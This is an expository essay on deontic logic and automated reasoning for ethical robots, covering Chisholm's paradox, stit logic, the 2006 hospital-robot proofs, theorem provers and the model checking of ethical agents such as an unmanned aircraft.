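Jones operates in the best world of all, so O(s|⊤) is true. Of the two worlds where he operates, he tells the patient in the better one, so O(t|s) is true. Of the two where he doesn't operate, he keeps quiet in the better one, so O(¬t|¬s) is true. Jones doesn't in fact operate, but this only places the actual world in one of the last two rows, so all four statements can be true together. The code also leaves some of the ranking open. A hospital that thought it worse to operate on an uninformed patient than not to operate could move the second row to the bottom without affecting any of the three rules.

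The repair gives up factual detachment. O(t|⊤) is also true in this ranking, since Jones tells the patient in the best world. The robot beside him can therefore prove that he ought to tell the patient and that, given ¬s, he ought not to. But it can't combine the second result with the fact ¬s to derive an unconditional O¬t. The logic doesn't determine which of the two obligations to act on.

Designers could instruct the robot to use everything it knows as the condition, but an obligation under one condition needn't hold under a narrower one. If a patient in severe pain ought to get a drug, it doesn't follow that a patient in severe pain on a Tuesday ought to get it, because the best worlds in the smaller set may be different. This flexibility is useful when the extra fact is an allergy. When the extra fact is irrelevant, like the day of the week, the drafters have to add premises to show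 that it makes no difference, and a robot knows many such facts.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the loss is. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, find two quite different kinds of conditional operator in the literature and conclude that each captures only part of what "ought" means. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (2021) is more critical of rankings. It argues that a ranking of worlds cannot adequately capture the natural description of Jones's case, which is that he violates his duty to his neighbours and therefore ought not to tell them he is coming.

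José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to keep factual detachment but restrict it. Their logic derives two sorts of obligation from O(B|A). B is actually obligatory if A is now fixed and B and not-B are both still possible. B is ideally obligatory if A would be fixed whatever the agents decided, and B and not-B are each possible under some decision they could have made. If Jones, the doctor, has decided not to operate, then ideally he ought to operate and tell the patient, but actually he ought not to tell. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this solution meets all nine requirements that Carmo and Jones set for it, but "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and it is unclear which sort of obligation should guide action. The two obligations can't both guide it, because no world satisfies both.

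Building a robot to act only on its actual obligations creates a loophole, because these obligations depend on what counts as fixed, which depends partly on what the agents have decided. If a robot has decided to withhold a drug, giving the drug is no longer "actually possible", so its actual obligation to give it lapses. Only an ideal obligation remains, which the robot has been built to ignore. To close this loophole, the designers would have to count other people's decisions as fixed and treat the robot's own as open.

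### Who ought to act

Like SDL, the dyadic logics above don't specify who should act. "It ought to be that the patient gets her drug" places no obligation on either of the ward's two robots to bring it. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, argues that even "it ought to be that robot 1 gives her the drug", which names the agent, differs from "robot 1 ought to give her the drug", and offers an operator for the second claim.

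His operator belongs to stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that". At any moment, time branches into many possible futures, called histories. An agent's available actions divide these histories into groups. The agent picks a group but doesn't control which of its histories comes about. It sees to it that A if A holds in every history in that group. A robot that injects a drug sees to it that the drug enters the patient's body, but if the drug sometimes fails, the robot doesn't see to it that the patient's pain stops.

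Each history also has a value. As Shea-Blymyer sets out the definitions, an action K′ is at least as good as K if, for every combination S of choices by the other agents,

Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for all h in K ∩ S and all h′ in K′ ∩ S.

K′ dominates K if this holds and the reverse does not. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A when every optimal action guarantees A.

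Horty's gambling example shows that "it ought to be that the agent gambles" can be true when "the agent ought to gamble" is false. An agent has 5 and can either keep it or stake it on a bet that returns 10 or nothing. There are three histories, worth 10 if the agent gambles and wins, 0 if it gambles and loses, and 5 if it keeps the money. If only the best history is acceptable, it ought to be that the agent gambles, because it gambles in that history. But gambling doesn't dominate keeping the money, because 0 is worse than 5, and keeping the money doesn't dominate gambling, because 5 is worse than 10. Both actions are therefore optimal, so it is false that the agent ought to gamble and also false that it ought to keep the money. The first claim assumes that the agent can choose to win, when it can choose only whether to gamble.

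The same method can handle conditional duties. In Shea-Blymyer's model of the cottage, having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7, so the owner ought to see to it that there is no fence. Given that there will be a fence, the model compares only the last two options, and the owner ought to make it white. The model fails if every available action leads to a fence, because this logic cannot express a duty that nobody can fulfil. Under this logic, a hospital that has run out of a drug would have no duty to give it, and so no failure to report.

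Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, gives axioms for a simplified version without time. The axioms cover operators for what holds in all worlds, for each agent's actions and for each agent's obligations, and they include a principle that any combination of the agents' choices is possible. She found the system complete, meaning that every formula true in all its models has a proof. She also found it decidable, because every consistent formula has a finite model. A program can search for a proof of a formula and for a finite countermodel at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed.

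These finite models need only the values 0 and 1, so a prover working from the axioms cannot use information about how much better one outcome is than another.

Bringsjord and colleagues built their two hospital robots on this logic. Murakami warns that its treatment of action is "too simple". According to Shea-Blymyer, Murakami had also argued in 2004 that the simplified logic is essentially the same as SDL and shares its paradoxes. If so, the 2006 robots could handle the Jones case no better than SDL can. Their designers wrote that they were still trying to modify and mechanise logics that could handle it.

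A separate problem is that SDL lets a prover infer "posting or burning the letter is permitted" from "posting the letter is permitted", and a robot that read this as a free choice might burn the letter. Ross's paradox is the corresponding inference for obligation, from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post it or burn it". That inference seems harmless, since burning the letter still breaks the original duty. Murakami notes the claim that some stit logics avoid Ross's paradox by requiring a real choice, but she finds that a stronger form returns if one assumes that agents can do what they ought to do.

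Deontic action logics seem better suited to the purpose, because they apply permission directly to actions. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) starts from a logic in which an action is permitted when every way of performing it is permitted. "Post or burn" is then permitted only if both posting and burning are. An action that is not forbidden needn't be permitted, so the logic can represent a code that doesn't cover an act. The 2006 rule depends on this distinction, which SDL's definition of permission removes.

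### Exceptions and conflicts

Suppose the ward's code requires the robot to give pain medication to patients in severe pain, and forbids it to give patients drugs they are allergic to. In SDL, these rules produce a contradiction when a patient in severe pain is allergic to the medication. The drafters could write the exception into the first rule, but they would have to do this for every pair of rules that might conflict.

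Defeasible deontic logic lets rules keep their simple form. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre explain in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* that when the facts satisfy a defeasible rule's condition, its conclusion holds presumably but not necessarily. In a typical version, the drafters rank rules that may conflict, and a conclusion stands if every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger one. Here the allergy rule would outrank the pain rule, so the robot ought to withhold the drug. If the drafters hadn't ranked the two rules, neither conclusion would stand, and the robot would have to consult its overseers.

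A proof in SDL remains valid no matter what premises we add, but new information can defeat a proof in a defeasible logic. If the robot proves that it ought to give the drug and an allergy test then comes back positive, the proof no longer supports giving it. Anyone checking such a proof has to examine the rules that could defeat the conclusion as well as those that support it.

A usable logic has to treat exceptions and violations differently. If broken duties were treated as exceptions too, "Jones doesn't operate" would cancel his duty to operate. This would remove the contradiction, but it would also imply that Jones did nothing wrong. Shea-Blymyer reports a general objection to this approach, which is that if a mechanism can release agents from their obligations, an observer may be unable to tell a violation from a permission to ignore the rule. The drafters therefore have to work out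 whether each "if not" in the English code refers to an exception or a violation.

### Acting on incomplete information

A dominance-based "ought" accounts for what other agents might do but ignores probabilities. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) introduces the Deontic Action Model Logic to address this. The logic simulates each available action and averages the values of the worlds the agent would then consider possible. The agent ought to perform the action with the highest average.

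The standard test is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Blocking the shaft they are in against the flood saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The expected number of survivors is (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the agent ought to block neither.

Applying three of the logics to the same two cases gives different verdicts throughout, if the gamble has even odds:

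| Meaning of "ought" | Gamble 5 for 10 or 0 | Miners' Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| True in the best worlds | It ought to be that the agent gambles | It ought to be that the agent blocks the shaft with the miners in it |
| Guaranteed by every undominated action | No duty to gamble and no duty to keep the money | No duty to choose any of the three actions |
| Highest expected value | A tie, so the agent ought to do each | The agent ought to block neither shaft |

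The tie is awkward, since the agent can't both gamble and keep its money. Cignarale accepts that several obligations may hold at once and leaves resolving them to other work.

A hospital example shows what the logic gains by representing knowledge. Alice can give a patient one of two drugs. The first almost always works, but does nothing for patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic. Given what she knows, the first drug has an expected value of 50, so she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient is allergic, which makes the first drug worth 0. The logic implies that Bethany ought to tell Alice, because Alice then ought to give the second drug.

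The logic treats all the worlds that an agent considers possible as equally likely and does not yet include probabilities. It also has no operators yet for permission and prohibition, so the 2006 rule cannot be stated in it. Cignarale gives proofs that its axioms are sound and complete, but one of the printed axioms appears to be wrong. It equates "the agent ought to do α, given not-φ" with "α is available, and it is not the case that the agent ought to do α, given φ". If φ is a contradiction, the agent never ought to do anything given φ, so the axiom makes every available action obligatory, including blocking shaft A. A prover that used the axiom as printed would therefore give a formally correct proof of the wrong verdict. The equivalence seems to hold if its right-hand side also requires α to have the highest expected value.

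### Testing logics by machine

Mistakes like this are a good reason to test a logic on a computer before relying on it in a robot. Writing a new prover for every candidate would be slow, and the results would be hard to compare. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes the LogiKEy framework, which avoids both problems by translating all of the candidates into higher-order logic. This language is very expressive because its formulas can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects.

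A deontic formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. The operator O is defined so that Oφ is true at a world w when φ is true at every world v that is acceptable from w. To try a different logic, a designer changes a few definitions and runs the same provers and model finders again. The framework has three layers, with logics at the bottom, ethical or legal theories above them, and applications at the top. If an application gives an absurd result, the designer can revise the theory or replace the logic beneath it.

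One case study used the European Union's data protection regulation. Benzmüller and colleagues combined two of its norms with a duty from a customer agreement and one fact:

- Companies must process personal data lawfully.
- If a company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed them lawfully, it must keep them.
- A company has processed some data unlawfully.

This has the same structure as Chisholm's example. The four statements were inconsistent in SDL, and their consequences included an obligation to "kill the boss". They were consistent in Carmo and Jones's logic and implied the duty to erase the data. They were also consistent in the group's preferred system, input/output logic, which treats norms as rules that take facts as input and produce obligations as output. Existing provers proved the duty to erase in this system within a few milliseconds, and a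 model finder correctly rejected two other conclusions. However, the encoding of input/output logic was an approximation, limited to a fixed number of facts.

A larger study formalised and automated an argument from moral philosophy, Alan Gewirth's "Principle of Generic Consistency", and the group had to extend its deontic logic to do so. Earlier work with the same technique was perhaps a more impressive test of machine checking. A prover found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in a prominent version of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and provers then confirmed that a slightly modified version was sound.

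The studies show that the method can expose a bad choice of logic with little effort. They are weaker evidence about whether it can run a robot, because a theory with three norms is very small, as were the theories in the trolley cases.

### Expressive power, speed and the best logic

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged a "legendarily strong tension" between how much a logic can express and how fast a program can reason in it. Their hospital logic could not express even Asimov's First Law, because saying that a robot must not bring about anything that injures a human requires quantifying over robots, humans and all possible states of affairs. The calculus that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later used for double effect is more expressive, but no program can settle every question in it.

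A prover is guaranteed to answer every question only if its logic is decidable, and decidability is easy to lose. KR, the one logic that passed Lokhorst's original test, is undecidable, and he says that endless indecision would be fatal for a robot on the battlefield or in a hospital. Shea-Blymyer reports that stit logic is undecidable with two or more agents. That result seems to concern groups acting jointly, since Murakami's logic allows several agents and is decidable.

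Higher-order logic is undecidable too, but Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often did not hinder their experiments. One reason is that a simple deontic formula stays simple after translation and falls in a decidable part of the larger logic, where provers can pass it to specialised programs. Another is probably that designers can wait for a proof or help the prover find it. This suggests that designers could compare candidates in an expressive logic, then give the robot a decidable fragment that covers its ward. The fragment will not cover everything, so the robot still needs someone to call when a case falls outside it.

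Benzmüller and colleagues expect the question of which logic is best to stay open for a long time, and they think the answer may depend on the application. Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, observed that after some fifty years, disagreement about the leading axioms showed no sign of ending. Applications also differ in their practical needs. A machine that sorts customer data may need a logic that handles exceptions but not probabilities, while a robot choosing between drugs needs one that handles both.

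Other differences are moral, and engineering cannot remove them. Each row of the earlier table builds in a different answer to how an agent ought to act under risk, such as whether it should risk 5 for an even chance of 10, or leave one miner to die for certain. Overseers who choose a code but leave the logic to the engineers therefore also leave them part of the ethical decision. The overseers could make that decision themselves without learning any logic, by giving verdicts on a set of test cases and having the designers discard every logic that contradicts those verdicts. SDL would fail for almost any robot that works with people, because sooner or later one of them will break a rule.

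## Proving that an action is permissible

Once a code and a logic are in place, somebody has to find the proofs. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues worked through a case set in a hospital's intensive care unit in 2020, where two robots are on duty overnight. R1 looks after H1, who is on life support. The staff expect to wean her off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but subject to extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls.

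Each robot could do one harmful thing. R1 could perform *term*, which ends H1's life support without authorisation so that her organs go to five people who would otherwise soon die on waiting lists. R2 could perform *delay*, which postpones H2's drug to save money for a hospital that is short of it.

### Four codes and four outcomes

The formulas belong to Horty's logic of agency. Here ⊖₁P means "R1 ought to see to it that P" and Δ₁P means "R1 sees to it that P", with the subscript 2 for R2. The letter O now names an ethical code, not the operator of standard deontic logic (SDL). There are four candidate codes:

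- J, a harsh utilitarian code: J → ⊖₁term
- J*, which extends J to the second robot: J* → J, and J* → ⊖₂delay
- O, which is closer to common sense: O → ⊖₂¬delay
- O*, which extends O to the first robot: O* → O, and O* → ⊖₁¬term

The paper's English version of J* assigns the duty to delay the drug to R1, but the formula assigns it to R2. The authors evidently meant the formula, since R2 looks after that patient, but a prover would have accepted either version.

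The authors then rank the outcomes:

| Life support (R1) | Pain drug (R2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps it on | R2 gives it on time | (+!!), the best |
| R1 keeps it on | R2 delays it | (−) |
| R1 ends it | R2 gives it on time | (−!) |
| R1 ends it | R2 delays it | (−!!), the worst |

Each row stands for a conditional. The first is (Δ₁¬term ∧ Δ₂¬delay) → (+!!).

The last premise is that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent when a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P. For R1, the premise is ⊖₁⊖₁P → Δ₁P, and R2 has its own version. The overseers then check whether (+!!) follows for each of the four codes, and it does only for O*.

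### The proof from O*

Bringsjord and colleagues did not print the proof, but they told readers that it was easy to construct. It can go like this:

1. O* (supposition)
2. O* → O (code)
3. O (from 1 and 2, modus ponens)
4. O → ⊖₂¬delay (code)
5. ⊖₂¬delay (from 3 and 4, modus ponens)
6. O* → ⊖₁¬term (code)
7. ⊖₁¬term (from 1 and 6, modus ponens)
8. ⊖₂⊖₂¬delay (from 5)
9. ⊖₁⊖₁¬term (from 7)
10. Δ₂¬delay (from 8 and the premise about stringent obligations)
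11. Δ₁¬term (from 9 and the same premise)
12. (Δ₁¬term ∧ Δ₂¬delay) → (+!!) (ranking)
13. (+!!) (from 10, 11 and 12)

Lines 8 and 9 need explanation because the codes state single obligations and the premise applies only to double ones. Bringsjord and colleagues leave it to a person working with an interactive reasoning system to prove that obligations are stringent. They say the formula has the same form as the modal logic theorem that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.

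Horty's definitions support the step. An agent's obligations depend on which of its available actions are optimal and don't vary with the action it picks. If R2 ought to give the drug, then it ought to do so whichever action it picks, so every optimal action guarantees that the obligation holds, which is what a double obligation means. Every obligation in this logic is therefore stringent, and the premise means only that the robots do whatever they ought to do.

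For the other codes, a countermodel shows that no such proof exists:

| Code | What the code and the premise imply | Countermodel, in which (+!!) is false |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | R1 ends life support and R2 gives the drug: (−!) |
| J* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | Both robots do so: (−!!) |
| O | R2 gives the drug | R2 gives the drug, but R1 ends life support: (−!) |

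The answer is "no" for both J and O, but J requires R1 to kill its patient, while O requires R2 to relieve pain and doesn't mention life support. An overseer who read each "no" as a finding of harm would be wrong about O.

Even for J*, the prover can't show that the best outcome fails to occur, although it can derive the worst one. The four conditionals give only sufficient conditions for each outcome and don't make the outcomes mutually exclusive. The drafters could fix this by replacing "if ... then" with "if and only if". The prover could then refute (+!!) from J and from J*, but not from O, and could show that O rules out the worst outcome. These results would help an overseer more than three identical failures to find a proof.

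### If the robots obey

The proof shows that O* is a good code for robots that obey it. Obedience is one of the premises, so the proof is no evidence that R1 or R2 will obey. Whether they do depends on their software, which none of the formulas describes.

The proof that R2 needs before it acts is shorter and doesn't use this premise. R2 ought to give the drug on time (line 5). The counterpart of axiom A3 then implies that R2 has no obligation to delay it, so giving the drug on time is permissible. A robot can therefore have a sound proof that each of its acts is permissible even if nobody can guarantee the outcome on the ward, which also depends on the other robot.

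Keeping the premise in a working robot's theory would be a mistake. Suppose R2 fails to give the drug and somebody records this as a fact. The prover can then infer that R2 was not obliged to give it, and therefore that neither O nor O* is in force. If the theory also states that O* is in force, it contradicts itself, and the prover can prove that any act is permissible. The premise is a version for agents of "whatever ought to be the case is the case", one of Lokhorst's undesirable formulas. It is useful for comparing codes before deployment, when everyone understands that it is an idealisation.

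Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, reworked the case without it. They used SDL because Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, had found that her version of Horty's logic was not essentially different from SDL. They stated that the ranking holds in every acceptable world, then added O* and the supposition that (+!!) is false in some acceptable world. They used a theorem prover called Hyper to check whether these could all be true together. They could not, because in every acceptable world R1 keeps the life support on and R2 gives the drug, so the ranking makes (+!!) true there. Further tests showed that J, J* and O do not guarantee the best outcome.

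Hyper proved that, given O*, the best outcome ought to occur. Furbach and colleagues describe this as a proof that this outcome "will come to pass". That is too strong, because the actual world may not be an acceptable one. The formula itself is a fair statement of what a code can guarantee.

The 2006 queries also omit half of the proposal, the rule that robots refrain from whatever they cannot prove permissible. The premise covers only the other half, that robots do what is obligatory. Under O, R1 has no proof that it may end H1's life support. If it follows the omitted rule, it leaves the life support on, and the ward gets the best outcome under O as well (provided that leaving a machine running doesn't need its own proof). The rule can't simply be added to the premises, because it refers to what is provable, and the logic has no formulas about provability.

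### Choosing a code by its best outcome

Bringsjord and colleagues present the four queries as a way to choose a code. The reasoner supposes each candidate in turn, searches for a proof of the best outcome, and keeps the code that yields one. They describe the codes as candidates for the robots to select, although their rule calls for a human to select. It makes little difference who runs the search, because the result depends on the ranking, which people supply.

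The paper uses plus and minus signs instead of numbers to avoid suggesting a utilitarian measure of value, but the order of the rows is still a moral judgement. Another overseer might think it best for R1 to end the life support, because five people would live, and for R2 to give H2 her drug. None of the four codes yields a proof of that outcome, but a fifth code combining J and O would, by steps much like those above, and the same method would then recommend killing H1. The five people on the waiting lists don't appear in any formula, so neither proof would show whether anyone had considered them.

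Judging codes by their outcomes also favours one kind of ethical theory, although the authors say they have no such preference. A believer in divine command holds that a code is binding whatever follows from obeying it. A defender could reply that the signs can express any ranking, including one based on how many duties each outcome violates. That seems right, but such a ranking already contains the verdicts the code is supposed to deliver, so the search only confirms that the ranking and the code match.

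An inconsistent code would also pass the test. If the drafters merged J with O*, R1 would have to both end the life support and keep it on. Every formula follows from that contradiction, including (+!!). The overseers therefore need to check each candidate for consistency first. Furbach and colleagues list this check as a separate task for Hyper because large codes are hard to check by eye. Hyper detected the inconsistency in a version of Chisholm's example about a thief. It can also test whether a proposed rule already follows from the existing ones.

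### How the provers work

The Rensselaer group encoded the logic in Athena, an interactive reasoning system. They used natural deduction, a style of proof in which the reasoner makes an assumption, derives something from it and then discharges it. For example, discharging the supposition in line 1 above leaves a proof of O* → (+!!). They encoded the logic's axioms and rules of inference but not its semantics, so the system never examines histories or their values.

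People and programs both contribute to proving that an action is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues require the system to be fully programmable and to have a precise syntax and semantics, so that people can verify the code that builds the arguments. The amount of human help required varies a lot. When Lokhorst tested his seven logics, one of the refutations required some human ingenuity.

The authors also invited readers to check the hospital case with any public theorem prover for first-order logic. The difficulty is that first-order logic has no operators for obligation. Their solution is to turn the formulas of the deontic logic into names. "Not" becomes a function n, "ought to see to it that" becomes a function o, and a predicate T marks the named formulas that count as theorems. The rule O* → ⊖₁¬term then becomes

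O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))

Since functions can be nested, this works for formulas of any depth. The logic's own rules become axioms about T. Modus ponens, for instance, becomes the axiom that if T holds of "if x then y" and of x, then T holds of y.

Anyone who follows this recipe has to avoid applying necessitation to facts. In the line above, T marks an obligation that holds only if O* is in force, so it is not strictly a theorem. A safe encoding therefore needs one predicate for what follows from the premises and another for what is provable without them.

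Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, members of the same group, later criticised both of the obvious ways to use a first-order prover. One is to treat operators such as "knows" and "ought" as ordinary predicates, which is fast but leads to contradictions. Suppose Moe is the owner of the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. A first-order prover may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, so it derives that the agent does know that the killer is Moe. The other way is to write the whole proof system into first-order logic, which is accurate but "excruciatingly slow". The 2006 recipe appears to use this second method.

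Their own program, ShadowProver, alternates between two sorts of reasoning. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, give a sketch of the algorithm:

1. Replace every formula that begins with an operator such as "knows" or "ought" with a new letter, so that the first-order prover cannot make substitutions inside it.
2. Run the first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
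3. Otherwise, restore the formulas and apply the special rules for the operators, which may add new formulas to the premises.
4. If there are new formulas, return to step 1. If there are none, report failure.

In the murder example, "the agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife" and "the agent knows that the killer is Moe" become two unrelated letters, and the contradiction disappears.

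One of the special rules is a more careful account of obedience than the 2006 premise. If an agent believes that a condition holds and that it ought to do something under that condition, then the agent has the goal of doing it. The rule does not specify whether the agent will succeed.

Govindarajulu and colleagues also want a prover for ethics to handle simple arithmetic and causation, explain its reasoning, and find the most ethical action in a situation, not just test one act at a time. Their program met only some of these requirements. They left proving the algorithm sound and complete for later work. Without a proof of soundness, users have no general guarantee that every proof it returns is valid.

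### How long a proof takes

The 2006 estimate was at most four million formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues believed that programs could already reason over sets of that size quickly enough, and they expected provers to keep getting faster.

Later tests were much smaller. For the hospital case, which has about a dozen formulas in SDL, Furbach and colleagues report that Hyper found the contradiction in 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including translation into its input language. Pellet, another reasoner, took 2.548 seconds. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), a shorter account of the same work, they say that comparisons with more reasoners are still needed. ShadowProver's times in the trolley cases also came from very small theories.

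The number of formulas is a poor guide to how long a proof will take to find. In one of Lokhorst's logics, the theorem prover Prover9 took several hours to derive two short formulas from about a dozen premises, and each derivation was about a hundred lines long. A robot with four million formulas might answer a question quickly if only ten were relevant and the prover could find them, but it might also take many hours on a question that looked simple. None of these experiments shows how often either would happen on a real ward.

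Even in a decidable logic, the answer may come too late. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expected efficiency problems with their own logic and suggested building a library of common proof patterns. They were "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software routinely overcome the same difficulty.

### When no proof arrives

The 2006 design suspends a robot that reaches no verdict. Suspending R1 is harmless as long as the life support runs by itself, but becomes harmful when H1 is due to be weaned off it, because somebody has to adjust the machine.

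R2 has a worse problem, the same one as the ward robot that stood still at the locked cabinet. Suspending R2 delays H2's drug, and O* forbids that delay whatever the reason. The premise behind lines 10 and 11 is then false, so the proof of the best outcome applies only to nights when R2 never has to stop and ask for help with H2's drug.

The harm a suspension causes depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime and how soon the overseers reply. An hour's wait may not matter for a routine blood test, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation could do more harm than by taking either option it was unsure about.

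The double-effect program of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord counts an action as not forbidden when the prover fails to derive a prohibition. A forbidden action can therefore pass that part of the test if the prover runs out of time before deriving the prohibition from the ethical code.

The same group later accepted that waiting is not always possible. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) assume that agents with conflicting reports will sometimes "simply need, before long, to make decisions". They propose an adjudicating agent that weighs competing arguments, allows for degrees of likelihood, and gives people a recommendation with its justification. On the ward, this could shorten the wait because the overseers would start from a reasoned proposal. But new information can overturn such a recommendation,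 so it offers less certainty than the proof the 2006 rule requires.

Before deployment, a hospital could also choose a waiting behaviour for each task and have the prover show that the code permits it. R1 might keep the life support at its last setting, and R2 might repeat the last dose that a doctor approved, up to a fixed maximum. The overseers would still have to anticipate why a robot might get stuck. Repeating the dose would be reasonable if the prover had run out of time, but dangerous if it had stopped because of a new report that H2 is allergic to the drug.

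## Enforcing the rules in a running agent

A proof that R2 may give its patient the drug has no effect until R2's software makes the robot act on it. Engineers can connect the proof to the robot's behavior either by verifying the software before deployment or by adding a component that checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out (runtime enforcement).

| | Verification before deployment | Runtime enforcement |
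|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The agent's program, or a model of it, and a formal property | The current situation, the rules and the proposed actions |
| Checks | Whether the property holds in every possible run | Whether each action complies with the rules in this situation |
| Returns | "Yes", or a run that violates the property | An approved action, a corrected action or a refusal |

Verification of this kind mostly relies on model checking, which examines every reachable state of a system's model to see whether a property always holds. Designers usually write the property in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Because the work happens in advance, it doesn't slow the robot down, but it covers only the situations in the model. Runtime enforcement deals with the situation the robot is actually in. However, it takes time at every step, and the robot may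 have no good action left by the time it runs.

### An aircraft that has to land somewhere

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied model checking to a program that makes ethical choices for an unmanned aircraft. Their system, Ethan, treats ordinary flight as ethical by default, on the assumption that engineers have already tested or verified the normal decision-making. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, ethical reasoning starts only in exceptional circumstances, when the aircraft may need a planner whose output is hard to verify in advance. It then works as follows:

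1. The planner returns several candidate plans.
2. It labels each plan with the ethical principles the plan affects. In the aircraft study, the labels described any collision that might take place and any violation of the Rules of the Air.
3. The agent ranks the plans by an ethical policy and selects the least unethical one.

Suppose the aircraft is running out of fuel, and its policy treats harm to people as worse than harm to animals, and harm to animals as worse than breaking the Rules of the Air. If the planner offers a busy road, a field of cattle and a closed runway, the agent chooses the runway. If the runway isn't an option, it chooses the field.

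This departs from the 2006 rule, since there may be no proof that landing among the cattle is permissible. But an aircraft without fuel can't use the 2006 fallback of stopping to ask the overseers. Dennis and colleagues verified a property that suits this situation better. If the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, it does so only because all the other available plans are worse.

The agent is a BDI agent, meaning that its program works with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A tool called AJPF can check such programs exhaustively. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF examines the same code that the agent will run, so engineers don't need to build a separate model that might not match the code. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that checking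 every execution of a real program is typically much slower than checking a model.

The number of cases can also grow very quickly, a problem known as state explosion. Suppose the planner offers three plans and the policy has five principles. Each plan may violate any combination of the five, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of violations per plan and 32³ = 32,768 for the three plans together. With ten principles there are more than a billion, without counting the aircraft's beliefs or position. Engineers can reduce the number by using fewer principles or grouping similar cases, but then the result covers less. They also can't count on repeating the check in flight when something unexpected happens. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) observed that model checkers at the time could not handle dynamic change in real time.

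A typical AJPF property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. An aircraft with a faulty navigation system could satisfy this property while flying in circles. Fisher made the same point in workshop slides, writing that verifying the agent shows "not what system does, but what it tries to do". Likewise, if the planner labels the busy road as empty, the agent will land on it and the verified property will still hold.

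The proof therefore covers the comparison of plans, a small part of the problem. It's still useful, because reversing one inequality in the code would make the aircraft look for the most harmful landing site, and testing might miss this if emergencies are rare. It's less clear which other properties to verify. Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that collecting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

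### Robots that predict consequences

Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, built robots that work out the consequences of their actions themselves, using a component called a consequence engine. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, describe how it evaluates actions by simulation before the robot's controller selects one. The engine runs in a loop:

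1. Generate: list the actions the robot could take next.
2. Predict: simulate each action in an internal model of the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby.
3. Evaluate: score each predicted outcome for safety and ethics, and pass the best action to the controller.

In Winfield's experiments, a robot tried to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from driving into a hole. When one "person" was in danger, it could block the way. When two were in danger, it sometimes kept switching between them until it was too late to save either.

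In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) developed a language for writing consequence engines as agents, rewrote a version of Winfield's case study in it, and used AJPF to check how the engine operated. A check like this can show that the engine never picks an action when another has a better predicted outcome. It does not test the scoring rule, so it would pass an engine whose rule somebody had altered to favour harm.

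The engine also takes the predictions as given, so it can reason correctly and still choose the wrong action. For example, if the internal model assumes that people walk in straight lines, the robot may block an empty path while a patient who has turned round walks into danger.

The robot that saved nobody shows a different limitation. At each moment, switching to the other person may have had the best predicted outcome, so the robot could have satisfied a property about single decisions at every step and still saved nobody. To rule this failure out, engineers would have to verify a property of the whole episode, such as "if the robot can reach one of the two people in time, it eventually does". That requires a model of how the people move, which makes the check larger and adds an assumption on which the result depends.

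### Deontic labels and temporal queries

Neither of these systems uses a deontic logic, since ranking plans or scoring outcomes doesn't require operators for obligation and permission. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) brought deontic categories into model checking. It adapted the aircraft case to an unmanned aircraft that has to avoid obstacles on its way to take-off.

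Each state of their model combines an obligatory, a permissible and a forbidden action. Their algorithm connects every state to every other, then deletes each transition that involves a forbidden action and adds a loop that leaves the aircraft where it is. NuSMV, a standard model checker, answers queries about the resulting model. The six queries took between 41 and 102 milliseconds each with 3 obstacles, and between 52 and 116 with 40.

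Ghosh and Smith conclude that the method scales, but the times are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each new obstacle adds one more sequence of states to the model, so the number of states seems to grow steadily, whereas state explosion occurs when possibilities multiply, for instance because several vehicles move at once.

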